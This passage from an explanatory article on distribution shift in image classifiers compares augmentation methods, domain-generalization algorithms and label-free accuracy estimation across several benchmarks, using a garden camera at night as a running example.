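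They also tested well-known augmentation methods on ten new corruptions, chosen to differ as much as possible from those in ImageNet-C, the standard test. A network trained with ordinary augmentation got about 58% of images wrong on both sets. The table shows how many percentage points each method cut from that error rate.

| Method | Gain on standard corruptions | Gain on dissimilar corruptions | Share of gain kept |
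|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment: combinations of alterations found by a search | 3.1 | 2.0 | 65% |
| AugMix: blends of several altered copies | 8.9 | 5.3 | 60% |
| Patch Gaussian: noise in square patches | 8.8 | 1.1 | 13% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 17.1 | 9.4 | 55% |

AugMix and Patch Gaussian look equally good on the standard test, but Patch Gaussian loses almost all its advantage on the new corruptions. Five models that were robust for other reasons showed no consistent decline, so the new corruptions don't seem to be harder in general. The result in the last row is less certain because that network also had different training settings.

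Broad augmentation still helps with many unplanned changes. In the controlled comparison by Jeon and colleagues, simple alterations worked best overall, and *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) describes augmentation as a dominant approach that consistently improves robustness to corruptions. All four methods in the table beat ordinary augmentation on both tests, though. But a high score on a standard test shows little about how a model will do at night unless some of the augmented photos look like night photos.

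### Algorithms for unseen sources

Domain-generalization algorithms are designed to use differences between training sources to prepare a model for a source it hasn't seen. Suppose a team has labelled photos from three trail cameras and wants a model for a fourth. An algorithm called CORAL pushes the network towards features whose average and covariance are the same for all three cameras. The team hopes these features will also work for the fourth.

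Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared CORAL and seven other algorithms with ordinary training on seven image collections, including PACS, Terra Incognita and coloured digits. In each test, they withheld one source and trained on the others. They gave every algorithm the same number of attempts to find good settings and repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

With settings chosen using validation images from the training sources, ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy on the withheld sources, and the best algorithm, CORAL, averaged 67.2%. No algorithm beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average under any of the three methods used to choose settings.

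One of those ways of choosing settings used labelled images from the withheld source, which a team normally wouldn't have. With settings chosen this way, an algorithm called IRM scored 70.2% on the coloured digits, against 58.5% for ordinary training. When the settings were chosen without those images, both scored about 52%. IRM could apparently overcome the bias in the colours, but only with settings that a team would have no reason to choose from the training data alone.

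Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz say ordinary training does well because of a larger network, strong augmentation and careful tuning. They also ask why a network that has seen only photos should be expected to classify cartoons. Each algorithm assumes that something stays the same across sources, but the training data can't confirm that this will hold for a new source.

The result has held up fairly well. *ERM++* (2023) presents a better-tuned version of ordinary training as a new baseline. The literature review in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) cites the ERM++ developers' claim that it beat all recent methods on the same tests, but still treats the success of ordinary training as unexplained. *ERM++* also reports that specialized methods work better when built on the new baseline, so careful tuning and specialized methods can be combined.

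A 2026 benchmark, *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, compares eight specialized methods with ordinary training on data that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. It concludes that the specialized methods bring only marginal improvements. The table shows average accuracy for ordinary training, a method called MOOSA, and a model trained directly on the new source. The last column is MOOSA's gain over ordinary training as a share of the directly trained model's gain.

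| Task | What changes | Ordinary | MOOSA | Trained on new source | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in kitchens | Kitchen | 59.8% | 63.8% | 71.1% | 35% |
| Actions by people, animals and cartoon figures | Type of figure | 68.9% | 71.0% | 92.8% | 8% |
| Motor faults | Operating conditions | 69.9% | 78.2% | 99.9% | 28% |
| Sentiment in videos | Dataset | 65.6% | 66.6% | 75.2% | 10% |

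Some of these gains were more than marginal. MOOSA did better than ordinary training on all four tasks, by more than eight points on the motors. But singling it out after seeing the results makes it look better than it is, and success on one task did not reliably predict success on another. MBCD, for example, was the best method in the kitchens and the worst on the motors, where it did slightly worse than ordinary training.

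MOOSA also trains the network on extra exercises that use several kinds of input, such as predicting features of the sound from the video. A camera that takes only still photos can't provide those inputs. On every task in the table, training on data from the new source helped far more than MOOSA did.

### Knowing when not to trust the model

If some loss remains, the garden camera's owner can reduce the harm by checking the photos that the model is likely to get wrong. A detector of unfamiliar inputs can help find them, although unfamiliar photos aren't always difficult. For a change as obvious as night, the camera's clock or infrared setting may be a good enough detector.

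The 2026 benchmark also tested how well models could detect their own errors and unfamiliar inputs. Some specialized methods made models more accurate but worse on these tests.

The owner might instead want to know how well the model does on night photos as a whole. Yu and colleagues measured how well ten label-free methods rank a set of models by their accuracy on shifted data. A rank correlation of 1 means a method puts the models in the right order, and −1 means it reverses the order. The researchers counted a method as effective on a dataset if its correlation was above 0.7. The table shows this count and the results for two of the ten methods. One is the confidence-threshold method described earlier. The other compares the answers of different models, since at least one must be wrong wherever two disagree.

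| Dataset | What changes | Effective methods | Confidence threshold | Agreement between models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial corruptions | 9 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| ImageNet-C | Artificial corruptions | 4 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| NICO++ | Backgrounds | 9 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| ImageNet Sketch | Photos to sketches | 4 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| FMoW | Year and region | 4 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| iWildCam | Trail camera | 0 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
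| Terra Incognita | Trail camera | 0 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital | 2 | 0.30 | −0.64 |
| CelebA | Tested on blond men | 0 | 0.39 | 0.16 |

Whether a shift is artificial or natural doesn't fully explain these results. Nine methods worked on the natural backgrounds of NICO++, but only four worked on the artificial corruptions of ImageNet-C, where the researchers used just the most severe ones.

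Spurious features explain some of the failures. For example, models trained on CelebA often label blond men "not blond" with high confidence. The problem disappeared when Yu and colleagues tested five methods on one class of PACS at a time, which creates subgroups without a strong spurious feature. But spurious features don't explain why no method was effective on either trail-camera dataset, where the main change is a new location.

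Even a perfect rank correlation doesn't mean that the estimates are accurate. If three models score 60%, 70% and 80% at night and a method predicts 85%, 90% and 95%, the order is right but every estimate is at least 15 points too high. That might be good enough for choosing between models, but not for deciding whether one is accurate enough to use at night.

The garden camera is most like the two datasets on which every method fell short, which is another reason for its owner to label a sample of night photos. The owner can reduce the loss by adding any photos that aren't needed to measure it to the training set.
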